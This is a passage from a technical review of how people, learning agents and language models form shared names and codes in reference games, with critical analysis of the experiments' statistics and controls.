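Someone who followed the rule exactly would have a = 1 and b = 0, and someone who ignored r would have a = 0. The fitted values were a = 0.51 and b = 0.48, so people accepted names much more often than the rule prescribed. They accepted about 99% of names when the rule's acceptance probability was 1, and 48% when it was 0.

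Okumura and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that people accept names at a constant rate (p < 0.001). They also found that the Metropolis-Hastings probability predicted people's decisions better than four other models did, and concluded that people use this probability to some extent.

The researchers did not test a simpler explanation. When a partner proposes the name that the listener already uses, the two fits are identical and r is 1. Accepting such a name changes nothing, so almost anyone would do it. If people always accepted names they already used and accepted the rest at random half the time, the fitted line would have a and b close to 0.5, provided that most of the other names fitted badly. The researchers found values very close to these. A fairer test would leave out proposals that matched the listener's current name.

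The data also contain little information about the exact form of the rule, because r was rarely between 0.2 and 0.8. One of the four rival models accepted names with a probability of 0.9 when r was above 0.5 and with a probability of 0.1 otherwise. Going by the fitted line, this model would agree with people in about 90% of cases when r is close to 1, compared with 99% for the Metropolis-Hastings rule. When r is close to 0, both would agree with people about half the time. This model therefore matches people less well mainly because of its 10% error rate, and a threshold without that error rate would probably have done as well as the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

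People also differed greatly, and for six of the 20 the rule was not significantly better than assuming a constant rate of acceptance. Okumura and colleagues fitted the line separately to each person's decisions on each set of colours. The value of a was zero or slightly negative in nine of these 40 fits, because the person had accepted almost every name. The paper nevertheless reports p < 0.001 for seven of the nine. These p-values should not count in favour of the rule, because a person who accepts everything gives no evidence of paying attention to r.

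### Pairing people with a naming agent

In the 2023 experiment, both partners saw the same colours, so they had little to learn from each other. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, gave a person and a computer agent different information about the same ten pictures. Each picture showed a notched circle whose colour, size and notch angle depended on which of three hidden groups it came from. The person saw the circle's size and notch angle, but its colour appeared as a shade of grey. The agent received the circle's brightness and colour as numbers. Neither could sort the pictures accurately alone.

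The partners took turns naming a picture A, B or C, 200 times in total. In all three conditions, the agent proposed names in the same way, and people were free to accept or reject them. The conditions differed only in whether the agent accepted the person's proposals according to the Metropolis-Hastings rule, accepted all of them or rejected all of them.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of 69. They excluded those who were inactive or did not follow the instructions, for instance by never changing a category or name. This is reasonable, but some of those excluded may have refused to adapt to a machine, so the remaining group was probably more cooperative than the general public.

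They measured accuracy with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings of the pictures agree on which pairs belong together. Random grouping would score 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1. If the true groups have four, three and three pictures, putting one picture in the wrong group can lower the score to 0.66, and a second mistake can lower it to 0.43.

The paper's other measure, agreement, compares the names a partner used in the last five rounds with the names that someone who had seen everything would ideally use. If the ideal is to call a picture A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the partner called it A 90% of the time and B 10%, the overlap is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

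| How the agent treated the person's names | Accuracy of the person's categories, start and end | Accuracy of the agent's names, start and end | Person's match with ideal names | Agent's match with ideal names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings rule (26 people) | 0.44, 0.49 | 0.06, 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Accepted all (20 people) | 0.39, 0.47 | −0.04, 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Rejected all (23 people) | 0.34, 0.32 | −0.06, 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

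The last column shows the clearest result: the agent that used the rule came much closer to the ideal names than the agent that rejected everything (p < 0.001). It had therefore learned something from the person that it could not observe itself. The agent that accepted everything also learned from the person in this way, and it did not differ significantly from the agent with the rule in match with the ideal names (p = 0.23) or in accuracy (p = 0.17).

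This leaves the main advantage of the rule unproven. In theory, an agent that accepts everything should lose its own evidence, as in the example with the dark picture. Average accuracy was 0.14 higher with the rule, but with groups of this size, a real difference that large would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time. Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the rule to be better than unconditional acceptance, or equivalent to it.

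Most of the rise in the agent's accuracy from 0.06 to 0.61 seems to come from the agent working out a consistent naming system from its own observations, rather than from its partner. The agent that rejected every name improved by 0.46 without taking anything from its partner, compared with 0.55 for the agent with the rule.

People's accuracy rose only slightly, by 0.05 with the rule and by 0.08 with the agent that accepted everything, and no difference between conditions was significant among people. The final gap between people who worked with the rule and those whose partner rejected everything was 0.17, but 0.09 of it existed before the game began. Okumura and colleagues point out that the constant rejection may also have frustrated people.

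The scores also don't measure how often the two partners used the same name. The researchers matched each partner's letters to the ideal names separately, in whichever way gave the best fit. A person who used A, B and C for the three groups and an agent that used B, C and A could both get a perfect score while disagreeing on every picture. The share of pictures that both partners gave the same letter at the end would have measured a shared vocabulary more directly.

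People were choosier as listeners than they were in the human pairs. The average fitted line had a = 0.65 and b = 0.20, so they accepted about 20% of names when the rule required rejection and 85% when it required acceptance. They may have been choosier because they trusted a computer less than a person, but they also had different pictures and fewer names to choose from. The fit again includes names that the listener had already used, so it is again unclear whether people weigh evidence as the rule does.

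### Putting people in the training loop

A person who helps develop a code by playing a game with an agent doesn't have to learn it from scratch afterwards. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argued for this kind of training in 2022, and *Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025) returns to the problem behind it. Partners need at least a partly shared vocabulary to communicate, and people build one by cooperating. Simulated agents also negotiate codes, but the results often differ from those of similar experiments with people. One explanation for the structure of human language is that people prefer simple systems, which are easier to learn. Agents may not have this preference, so researchers have proposed either building human-like biases into them or giving them human feedback while they learn.

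The case is plausible, and Talking Heads offers some support, since a few human words did spread among the agents. The best argument against it is that people are slow, get tired, and need to be paid. In the 2025 experiment, 200 namings took about 90 minutes and cost 2,000 yen (about $13) per person. At that rate, the 400,000 games of the first Talking Heads run would take 2,000 people a total of 3,000 hours and cost about $26,000. That may be affordable once, but researchers usually train agents many times while they adjust the design.

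Researchers also can't simply reuse data recorded with one agent to study how people would behave with another, because what a person does next depends on how the agent has responded. Okumura and colleagues give this as a reason for testing only three conditions, since each new one would have needed a new group of people.

Even two people need a lot of time to build a code from nothing. Kouwenhoven had 23 pairs play a game in which each player moves around four coloured squares and tries to finish on the same colour as their partner. Players could see each other's movements but not the colours, so they could communicate only by moving. A typical solution was to go to red by default and use a repeated pattern of moves to suggest another colour. The pairs played for 40 minutes, or 256 rounds on average, and only 14 of the 23 developed a reliable system. A machine that fails to agree on a code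 with some of its human partners is therefore not necessarily worse at this than a person.

Training agents with imitations of people is one way to save human time. Kouwenhoven trained a separate neural network on the moves of each of the 46 players. Networks that read each sequence of moves in order predicted the player's next move with 83% accuracy, and networks that also read it backwards reached 97%. The second figure is less useful here because reading backwards uses what happened after the predicted move, which would not be available in a live game. Kouwenhoven built the networks to study human behaviour, not to replace players. Each network also learned from games with only one partner, so it might poorly predict how the same person would adapt to an unfamiliar machine.

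A machine that learns quickly needs less of people's time. The agent in the 2025 experiment had only ten pictures and three names, and it built a useful naming system in a single session, although its names were still changing at the end. Neural agents that start from nothing usually need far more practice. They could do most of it with artificial partners that already understand English, as the sender trained by Vaduguru and colleagues did, and then play fewer rounds with people. Language models also start with much more knowledge than the naming agents had, so people can feasibly use an artificial language with them within one session.

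## Forming codes and conventions with language models

A language model can use in-context learning to adapt to a human partner during a session without retraining. Researchers put a record of the earlier rounds into its prompt, and the model uses the record to choose its next message or guess.

In two experiments, people and language models developed conventions together, taking turns as sender and receiver. In one, the partners reworked a list of made-up words, and human-model pairs did somewhat worse than human pairs. In the other, the partners described ambiguous figures in English, and human-model pairs did much worse than two people or two copies of the model.

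### Reworking a list of made-up words

Each word in *Shaping Shared Languages* stood for a group of coloured shapes, with three shapes, three colours and three amounts making 27 possible meanings. The starting words were random, so no part of a word like "watopo" stood for a colour or a shape, and people had to learn each word separately. After two rounds of exposure, they guessed 47.0% of the words correctly but could produce only 10.4% themselves, or one or two of the 15 words.

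The partners then played four rounds of 30 games, in which the receiver chose among four candidates. Human pairs succeeded in 51.8% of games in the first round and 79.8% in the last, compared with 25% by chance. They improved largely by dropping the words they had struggled to learn. They kept only fragments and combined these in more regular ways. For instance, one pair doubled a word to show the amount, so that "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. Pairs did better when similar meanings had similar words, and people with such languages also named the 12 new meanings more consistently (r = .826).

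The other 15 people played with Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers told them that their partner was human, and nine believed it. The model's prompt listed the words and their meanings, and during the games it also showed whether the last attempt with each meaning had succeeded. Whenever the model produced a new word for a meaning, that word replaced the old one in the list. The model therefore had almost no trouble remembering words, and with the answers in its prompt, it guessed 97.3% of them correctly in the learning phase.

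Mixed pairs succeeded in 66.2% of games and finished below both human pairs and pairs of models. If that figure is for the last round, a standard test of the difference between mixed and human pairs gives p ≈ 0.03, which is moderate evidence with 15 pairs in each group. The researchers suggest that mixed pairs might have done better with more rounds.

Languages shaped by two models differed from those shaped by two people. When naming all 27 meanings at the end, human pairs used about 23 different words and model pairs about 17. The models' words were also longer, and their parts came in a more fixed order. A word with several meanings still works if only one of them is among the candidates, but the receiver has to use the candidates to work out which meaning applies. The researchers suggest this may be harder for people.

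Languages from mixed pairs were closer to the human ones in word length, number of different words and variety of word parts. The paper concludes that the model was the more flexible partner. That may be right, but people produced some of the words in these languages, which would make the average more human even if the model had not adapted. A better test would compare only the model's words in mixed pairs with those it used with another model.

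### Naming figures with GPT-5

Tangrams are figures made from simple geometric pieces. Many look vaguely like a person or an animal, but they have no standard names, so two people talking about them have to come up with their own. The pair usually starts with long descriptions and ends with short names.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared human pairs, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs at this task. The participants were 109 students and OpenAI's GPT-5, accessed in October 2025. Each pair saw the same ten figures for 50 rounds. In each round, the director described a marked figure and the matcher tried to pick it out. Both then saw the right answer and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles. The students did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

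Every figure was the target once in each block of ten rounds. A random guess is right 10% of the time, but a player who rules out the figures that have already come up will average 29% without understanding any description.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, end | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
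| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

GPT-5's first descriptions were often unclear even to a copy of itself, so the model pairs did not start with a shared code. They improved quickly, reaching 86% in the second block, probably because of the feedback. Once the record links a long description to a figure, a director can repeat the description and the matcher can look it up there, without seeing why it fits. People would struggle to remember ten descriptions of 56 words each. GPT-5 also had no reason to shorten its messages, since long ones carried no penalty.

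Mixed pairs improved too, but they finished more than 20 points below human pairs. Earlier agents had also done worse with people than with the partners they trained with, but GPT-5 had not trained with its copy on this game.

The transcripts suggest what may have gone wrong. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions mostly compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. Only 5% did so in model pairs, where the rest described shapes or mixed the two styles. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 was the director and a person was the matcher, GPT-5 also showed no clear sign of reusing more of a description that had worked the last time, as directors did in all other combinations. People who had learned what one of its descriptions meant therefore couldn't count on seeing it again.

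Jones and colleagues also measured how much of the wording stayed the same from one block to the next. If A and B are the sets of words in two successive descriptions of a figure, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. By the last block, this was 0.43 for human pairs, about 0.3 for mixed pairs and about twice the human figure for model pairs.

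This measure penalises shortening. Someone who cuts a description of 20 different words to six of those words scores only 6/20 = 0.30. The model pairs' high score therefore doesn't mean that they had stronger conventions than people. The comparison between human and mixed pairs is more informative, because human pairs scored higher despite shortening their descriptions faster.

### A prompt for more human descriptions

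In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. They instructed the model to compare figures to familiar things, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. They adjusted this prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled people's. For example, a description might start as "leaping dancer" with details about the head, arm and leg, then lose the details and end as "leaping dancer".

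The researchers analysed 39 games between a person and GPT-5 with the new prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 between two people. With the new prompt, descriptions in mixed pairs were about as short as in human pairs, with a similar mix of comparisons and geometric descriptions. GPT-5 also became more likely to reuse wording that had worked. Of the people who played with this version, 59% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% of those who played with the original version and 84% of those who played with a real person.

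However, accuracy was only slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) and still far below that of human pairs (p < 0.001), and the overlap in wording also remained lower. Short descriptions were enough for two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt to achieve very high accuracy, although the researchers had tuned the prompt on games of this type, which gave the model pairs an advantage.

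### Different readings of the same figure

Jones and colleagues propose that people and GPT-5 interpret the figures differently. A name such as "leaping dancer" is useful only if both partners can see a dancer in the figure, or can at least remember which figure the name belongs to. Two people are likely to see similar things, and so are two copies of a model. On this view, forming a convention depends on how the partners are paired as much as on either partner's ability.

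The second experiment makes this explanation more plausible by ruling out message length as the main cause. But it did not measure what either partner saw in the figures. The researchers could have asked people and GPT-5 to name each figure before the game, then checked whether mixed pairs failed most often on the figures they had named differently.

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. Four open models were given transcripts of games in which people had described 12 tangrams, and had to pick the figure that matched each description. Without any earlier rounds, the models scored slightly above the chance level of 8%, while people who had not played in the games did much better from the start. When the transcript included earlier rounds from the same game, the models improved to around 80%.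 With rounds from other groups' games, they scored 30% to 50%.

These models were therefore poor at inferring why a person had chosen a name, but good at learning the name from labelled examples. They had more help than the human readers because they were given the correct figure, while the readers were told only whether each answer was right. They were also smaller than GPT-5 and may have been worse at recognising shapes.

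The results fit the low accuracy of mixed pairs in the first block, but they make the later blocks harder to explain, because GPT-5 also saw the correct answer after every round and could have learned its partner's names. People may have made most of the remaining errors while trying to follow GPT-5's descriptions. Jones and colleagues report a single accuracy score for mixed pairs, which combines rounds directed by the person with those directed by the model, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

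People may also have put less effort into the game when they suspected they were playing with a machine. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings if they thought their partner was an AI system. The accuracy gap remained when most people took GPT-5 for a human, so this is unlikely to explain all of it.

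### Matching baskets with fixed roles

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, kept each partner in the same role throughout, which shows how well a model does in each role. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 16 and put them in that order. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked. They played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time. The model was GPT-5.2, set to answer without first reasoning at length.

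| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

People understood GPT-5.2's descriptions well at first, slightly better than they understood each other's, but accuracy fell by roughly 46 points over the game. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked it questions, found the answers unhelpful and gave up. When the person was the director, accuracy stayed low and the pair needed far more messages, partly because the model kept asking for confirmation.

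The fall in accuracy overstates how unclear the model's descriptions became, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. A matcher who understood every word would still put them in the wrong places. Ordering errors are a serious fault in a partner, but they are a different problem from failing to agree on names.

In both experiments, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs, but the results differed for pairs of models. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99% with the tangrams, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% with the baskets. The reasoning setting may explain part of this difference, since GPT-5 used "low" reasoning and GPT-5.2 used none in the main experiment. When Zeng and colleagues let both copies of GPT-5.2 reason at a low, medium or high level, the steep decline disappeared and the pairs finished with 92% to 100%. Zeng and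 colleagues saw no evidence of growing common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets out of 12 has almost no room to improve. They ran each of these settings only once or twice, so the evidence is limited.

The tasks also differed in how much there was to learn. GPT-5.2 could describe a basket clearly from the start, so its partner gained little from remembering earlier descriptions. GPT-5's first descriptions of the tangrams were poor, so feedback could improve them a lot.

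Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies. The pairs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50%, and those with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8% or 63%, depending on which model was the director. These results also come from one or two games each, but they suggest that a model can have the same sort of trouble with an unfamiliar model as a person does. We would expect this if success depends on how similarly two partners interpret what they see.

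Other tests of model pairs have been less favourable than those with GPT-5 and tangrams. Zhao and Conwell tested five models in 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. According to *TRACE* (2026), none formed conventions comparable to those of human pairs, who improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of GPT-5 models were right in 95% of rounds, but they hardly shortened their descriptions and made more errors in later rounds. The figures came in different colours, which probably made the first descriptions easier than in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The researchers also compared real partners with artificial pairs, made by combining rounds from two separate games. About 98% of GPT-5's messages contained shared wording in both cases, so shared wording alone is weak evidence that two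 models have agreed on anything. However, the measure could hardly have detected a difference, because GPT-5's messages were roughly eight times as long as people's and one shared expression was enough to count. A rise in accuracy from 56% to 99% is better evidence that a pair has learned something during the game.

Results with newer models still depend on the prompt. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 was told directly to reuse and shorten its descriptions, it did so and remained accurate. When the prompt only asked it to be informative and concise, it kept writing full descriptions. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tangram experiment that pairs people with a model newer than GPT-5, so it is unknown whether the gap in mixed pairs has narrowed.

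### Training a model to use shorter names

Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to develop short names that people can understand, instead of relying on a prompt. The sender was the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In simulated games, it wrote four possible messages for each target, and a machine receiver responded to each one. The researchers then trained the sender to prefer the shortest successful message to any that was longer or had failed.

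Suppose the four messages are "dog asleep on a red sofa", "dog on sofa", "red sofa" and "dog", and only "dog" fails. "Red sofa" is the shortest message that works, so training makes the sender more likely to produce it and less likely to produce the other three. The sender also sees the earlier rounds, so it can learn that a short name is more likely to work once the receiver has seen a longer description.

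The method worked with tangrams as well as photographs. Over the game, messages about tangrams became 29% shorter and people's success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people also answered 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams.

The sender needed both parts of the reward. When the researchers rewarded only success, people understood the messages slightly better, but the messages grew 7% longer over the game and people took longer to answer. When the researchers rewarded only short messages, a machine receiver did little better than chance. Some human senders also did not shorten their messages and kept writing new, long descriptions, and their human partners responded more slowly.

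These results look much better than those of the mixed pairs in the GPT-5 experiment, but the task was easier in two ways. People chose among four pictures instead of ten, and the model was always the sender, so it never had to interpret a name that a person had invented. The researchers had also trained the part of the model that processes images on people's descriptions of tangrams. This training may have led the model to interpret the figures more as people do, which would fit the explanation that Jones and colleagues propose. A version without this training, tested with people on the same figures, would show how much the training contributed.

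### Codes from model teams that people have not tried to read

Teams of models can also develop codes that look very different from English. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models treat a fictional cube-shaped alien. One model could see the symptoms and act on them, and the other knew the treatments. Every character they sent used up a second of the available time. In some games, they could discuss their code between rounds without using up any time.

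Models from Anthropic and OpenAI developed compact codes when they had only 150 characters per round and a chance to discuss. In one code, "@L12gA" meant to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Many of the codes had reusable parts, and the models could sometimes interpret combinations they had never used.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe these languages as incomprehensible to humans but report no test with human readers. Their evidence is that the messages look strange and that GPT-2, an older language model, predicted them poorly. This shows that the messages are unlike ordinary English, but not how well a person could read them, especially with practice. Someone who knew the list of treatments might well guess that "L12g" means left, 12 seconds and gentle, but could not guess what "P6" means, because the treatment numbers are arbitrary.

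The researchers tested whether new models could learn the codes by replacing one member of a team with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions about the code. Newcomers generally did better the more rounds they had seen, but results varied greatly between codes. With one code from GPT-5.4, the team succeeded in 97% of rounds after the change, compared with 85% for the original team. With one from Claude Opus 4.7, the team succeeded in 55% of rounds, compared with 94% for the original team. Similarity to English did not seem to determine which codes were easy to learn. Newcomers asked fewer questions about terms that they could break into parts.

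People could take the newcomer's place in the same experiment. They would see the messages together with the symptoms and treatments, then try to follow new instructions. Comparing codes with and without reusable parts would show whether such parts help people as much as they seem to help models.

A glossary would probably help people a great deal, judging by results with models. In the flag experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, a glossary of GPT-4o's deliberately obscure language raised scores from 53% to 98% for GPT-4o itself, from 27% to 94% for Qwen, and from 12% to 88% for Pixtral. The human participants never saw the glossary, so their low score does not show how well they could have used the language after learning its vocabulary.

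## Whether correct guesses show shared concepts or shortcuts

A correct guess doesn't prove that a person and an agent share a concept, because a label or glossary can help people pick the right picture even when the agent chose its symbol for a reason they wouldn't guess. Suppose people know a symbol as "dog", but the agent sends it for any dark shape on a light background. Someone who looks for a dog will usually be right, as long as most of the dark shapes are dogs.

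### Success with random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni retrained the agents from the 2017 two-picture game and then tested them on random noise. In one version of the game, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have discouraged them from relying on details of a particular picture.

| Training | Test with the same photographs | Test with different photographs | Test with noise |
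|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

(Chance is 50%.)

The agents can't have succeeded on noise by naming objects, because noise contains none. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two pictures and had not learned to recognise concepts.

The evidence that the agents compared their inputs is stronger than the evidence that they compared low-level properties. The agents received a list of 4,096 numbers from a vision network rather than pixels, and in the noise test, random numbers seem to have replaced this list. Two random lists almost always differ in any given feature, so a code based on comparison would work on noise even if the feature represented something as familiar as fur.

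The researchers also swapped the target and the distractor in pairs of noise inputs. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which they took as a further sign that the sender was comparing the two. But a sender that described only the target would also change its symbol in 99% of pairs if it used its 100 symbols equally often and the two targets were unrelated. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would be more informative, because a sender that described only the target would then repeat its symbol.

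### How closely the agents' representations matched

To find out what had happened inside the agents, Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It compares how two systems represent the same set of pictures:

1. For each system, calculate how similar its representations of every pair of pictures are.
2. Rank the pairs by similarity.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

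If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

Suppose one agent's similarities are 0.9 for cat and dog, 0.2 for dog and truck, and 0.1 for cat and truck, and another agent's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same pairs. Both agents rank the pairs in the same order, so ρ = 1. If a third agent ranked them in the opposite order, its ranks would differ from the first agent's by 2, 0 and −2, and ρ would be 1 − 48/24 = −1.

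The table compares the agents with each other and with the input, meaning the vision network's description of each picture.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
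| Different photographs, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful agents represented the pictures in almost the same way as one another, but not much like the input. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender. A person who tried to learn the code from examples would wrongly expect the avocados to go together.

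These scores compare the agents with a vision network, not with people. Researchers could include people by asking them to rate how similar the pictures are, but the guessing experiments did not collect such ratings. Even a high score would not settle whether people and agents share concepts. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) notes that such measures capture how items relate to each other, without directly testing whether two systems use them in the same way.

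### Giving each agent a different view

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried to remove the shortcut by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring each photograph during training, separately for the sender and the receiver. The exact brightness of a spot is then useless as a message because it differs between the two versions, but an object such as a dog is usually still recognisable in both.

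The sender had 2,048 symbols, and the receiver chose among 128 pictures. The agents learned visual features from 1.3 million photographs without using labels, whereas the sketching agents relied on a vision network trained with ImageNet labels. The test pictures were unaltered.

| Views in training | Vision networks | Success with photographs | Success with noise | Match with human categories | Closeness of categories |
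|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance | Not above chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 | 0.15 |

(Chance is 0.8% for both kinds of success.)

Training agents on altered views reduced their success with noise to chance and their success with photographs by about ten points. When the researchers also altered the test pictures, agents trained on identical views won 1% to 2% of games, compared with about 65% for agents trained on altered views. The first group's high scores had thus depended on details that cropping, recolouring or blurring destroys.

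The noise result is harder to interpret. The noise here consisted of actual images passed through the vision networks. A network that has learned to ignore fine texture may produce nearly the same output for all such images, in which case no code could distinguish them, whatever its symbols meant. The number of candidates may also matter. When Dessì and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 sender for games with 128 pictures, it scored at chance on noise even without altered views, but it also succeeded in only 31% of games with photographs.

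The researchers therefore measured readability separately. The fifth column of the table shows normalised mutual information, which is the information that symbols and human categories share, divided by the average of their entropies:

nMI = I(symbol; category) / ½[H(symbol) + H(category)].

Random groups would score close to 0.50, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.58 is more meaningful than its size suggests. With 50,000 test photographs and about 2,000 symbols, each symbol covers only about 24 photographs. Even if the photographs were grouped at random, knowing the symbol would narrow 1,000 categories to about 24, which is about 5.4 bits of information. Dividing this by an average entropy of about 10.5 bits gives a score of 0.51. Uneven use of the symbols would lower that score somewhat, and a permutation test found that 0.50 was above chance. Still, most of the match with human categories beyond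 chance seems to have come from the altered views.

The last column shows how close the categories under one symbol are in WordNet, a database that arranges words into a hierarchy of kinds. A score of 1 means identical categories. This score more than doubled with altered views for agents with separate vision networks. On both measures, these agents did about as well as an automatic method that sorted the photographs by visual features.

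Some symbols covered groups that people can recognise but have no single word for, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or objects that glow in the dark. Someone who learned one of these symbols as "bird" would often pick the right picture, but would not know how to choose between a bird on a branch and one in the water. Dessì and colleagues did not test the symbols with people.

### Keeping the agents close to the pictures

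Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, tried to control the representations directly. They first confirmed the 2018 finding with three other vision networks. As the agents learned to communicate, their representations grew more alike and moved away from the input. The agents still did better than chance on noise, even though the distractors in training came from the target's category.

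The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

L = (1 − ρ_SR) + (1 − ρ_SI) + (1 − ρ_RI).

The three correlations are the RSA scores for sender and receiver, sender and input, and receiver and input. The scores from the 2018 game with identical photographs would give a penalty of 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.36.

The penalty kept all three scores high without reducing success with ordinary photographs. But the agents still did better than chance on noise, and they did not improve on Winoground, a set of paired pictures that show the same things related in different ways. One pair shows a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. The penalty affects how agents represent pictures, not what their messages mean, so agents can represent a picture faithfully and still send an obscure message about it.

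Topographic similarity is a common score for whether similar inputs get similar messages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that, without the penalty, it was strongly correlated with how closely the two agents' representations matched (r = 0.84). A high score may therefore partly reflect the agents' adaptation to each other, which makes the score a poor way to choose a code for people to learn.

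### Why the game allows arbitrary groups

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a code can be perfect for the referential game even if its groups are arbitrary. Suppose that the sender describes only the target, the game draws the distractor at random, and the receiver can learn any rule. With two candidates, the best code is the one that minimises

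Σ P(m)²,

where P(m) is the share of pictures that get message m. This sum is the probability that both candidates have the same message, which forces the receiver to guess. It depends only on the sizes of the groups. With ten equally common messages, the sum is 0.1 and the agents win 95% of games, whether each message stands for a kind of animal or for a random tenth of all pictures. A person could learn the random groups only by memorising them.

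The result is different if the receiver has to reconstruct the target. Its best answer is then the average of all the pictures that get the same message, so the agents do better when those pictures are similar, as with VQ-VIB.

In experiments with pictures of simple shapes, the codes from the referential game were not completely arbitrary, since pictures with the same message varied 18% less than they did after Ben Zion and colleagues randomly reassigned the messages. For agents trained on reconstruction, the reduction was 48%. But these agents identified the target among 41 candidates only 32% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained on the game. Codes that group pictures more meaningfully can therefore be less effective for identifying the target.

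### What a broad category is worth

People can also succeed without understanding a symbol precisely. Suppose a message tells someone only which broad category the target belongs to. If the two pictures come from different categories, they choose correctly, and otherwise they guess. With q as the share of pairs that cross the category line,

accuracy = q + (1 − q)/2.

CIFAR-10's six animal and four vehicle classes form 45 pairs, of which 6 × 4 = 24 combine an animal with a vehicle. For random pairs, q = 24/45, and accuracy is about 77%. Someone could reach this score without being able to tell the cat symbol from the horse symbol. In the labelled-map test, every pair combined an animal with a vehicle, so q was 1 and telling animal symbols from vehicle symbols would have been enough for 100%.

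If people recognise the category with probability p, and otherwise guess, their accuracy is ½ + pq/2. The 70% average in the map test corresponds to p = 0.4. If the category was all they knew, the same people would have scored only about 61% with random pairs of classes.

A very coarse code could also produce the 68% in the 2017 crowd test. If three quarters of the pictures belonged to one group and a quarter to another, q would be 0.375 for random pairs, and people who recognised only the group would score 69%. People may not have relied on such a division, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

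Recognising a broad category helps much less when there are more candidates. With one picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, someone who knows only whether the target is an animal or a vehicle still has to choose among six animals or four vehicles. Guessing within the right category gives an average accuracy of 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 20%. The photographs in *Learning to Draw* had the same split of six animals and four vehicles. In its object-class game with 20 lines, people without feedback scored 23.9%, which is not clearly better than recognising only "animal" or "vehicle". Their score of 38.9% with 50 lines is harder to explain by category alone.

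### Controls that separate the explanations

Four controls can help to show what a correct guess is based on. The table gives the result to expect under three explanations.

| Control | Person and agent share a specific concept | They share only a broad category | The agent uses a visual detail that often accompanies the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled symbols | People at chance | People at chance | People at chance |
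| Distractors from the target's category | People above chance | People at chance | Depends on the detail |
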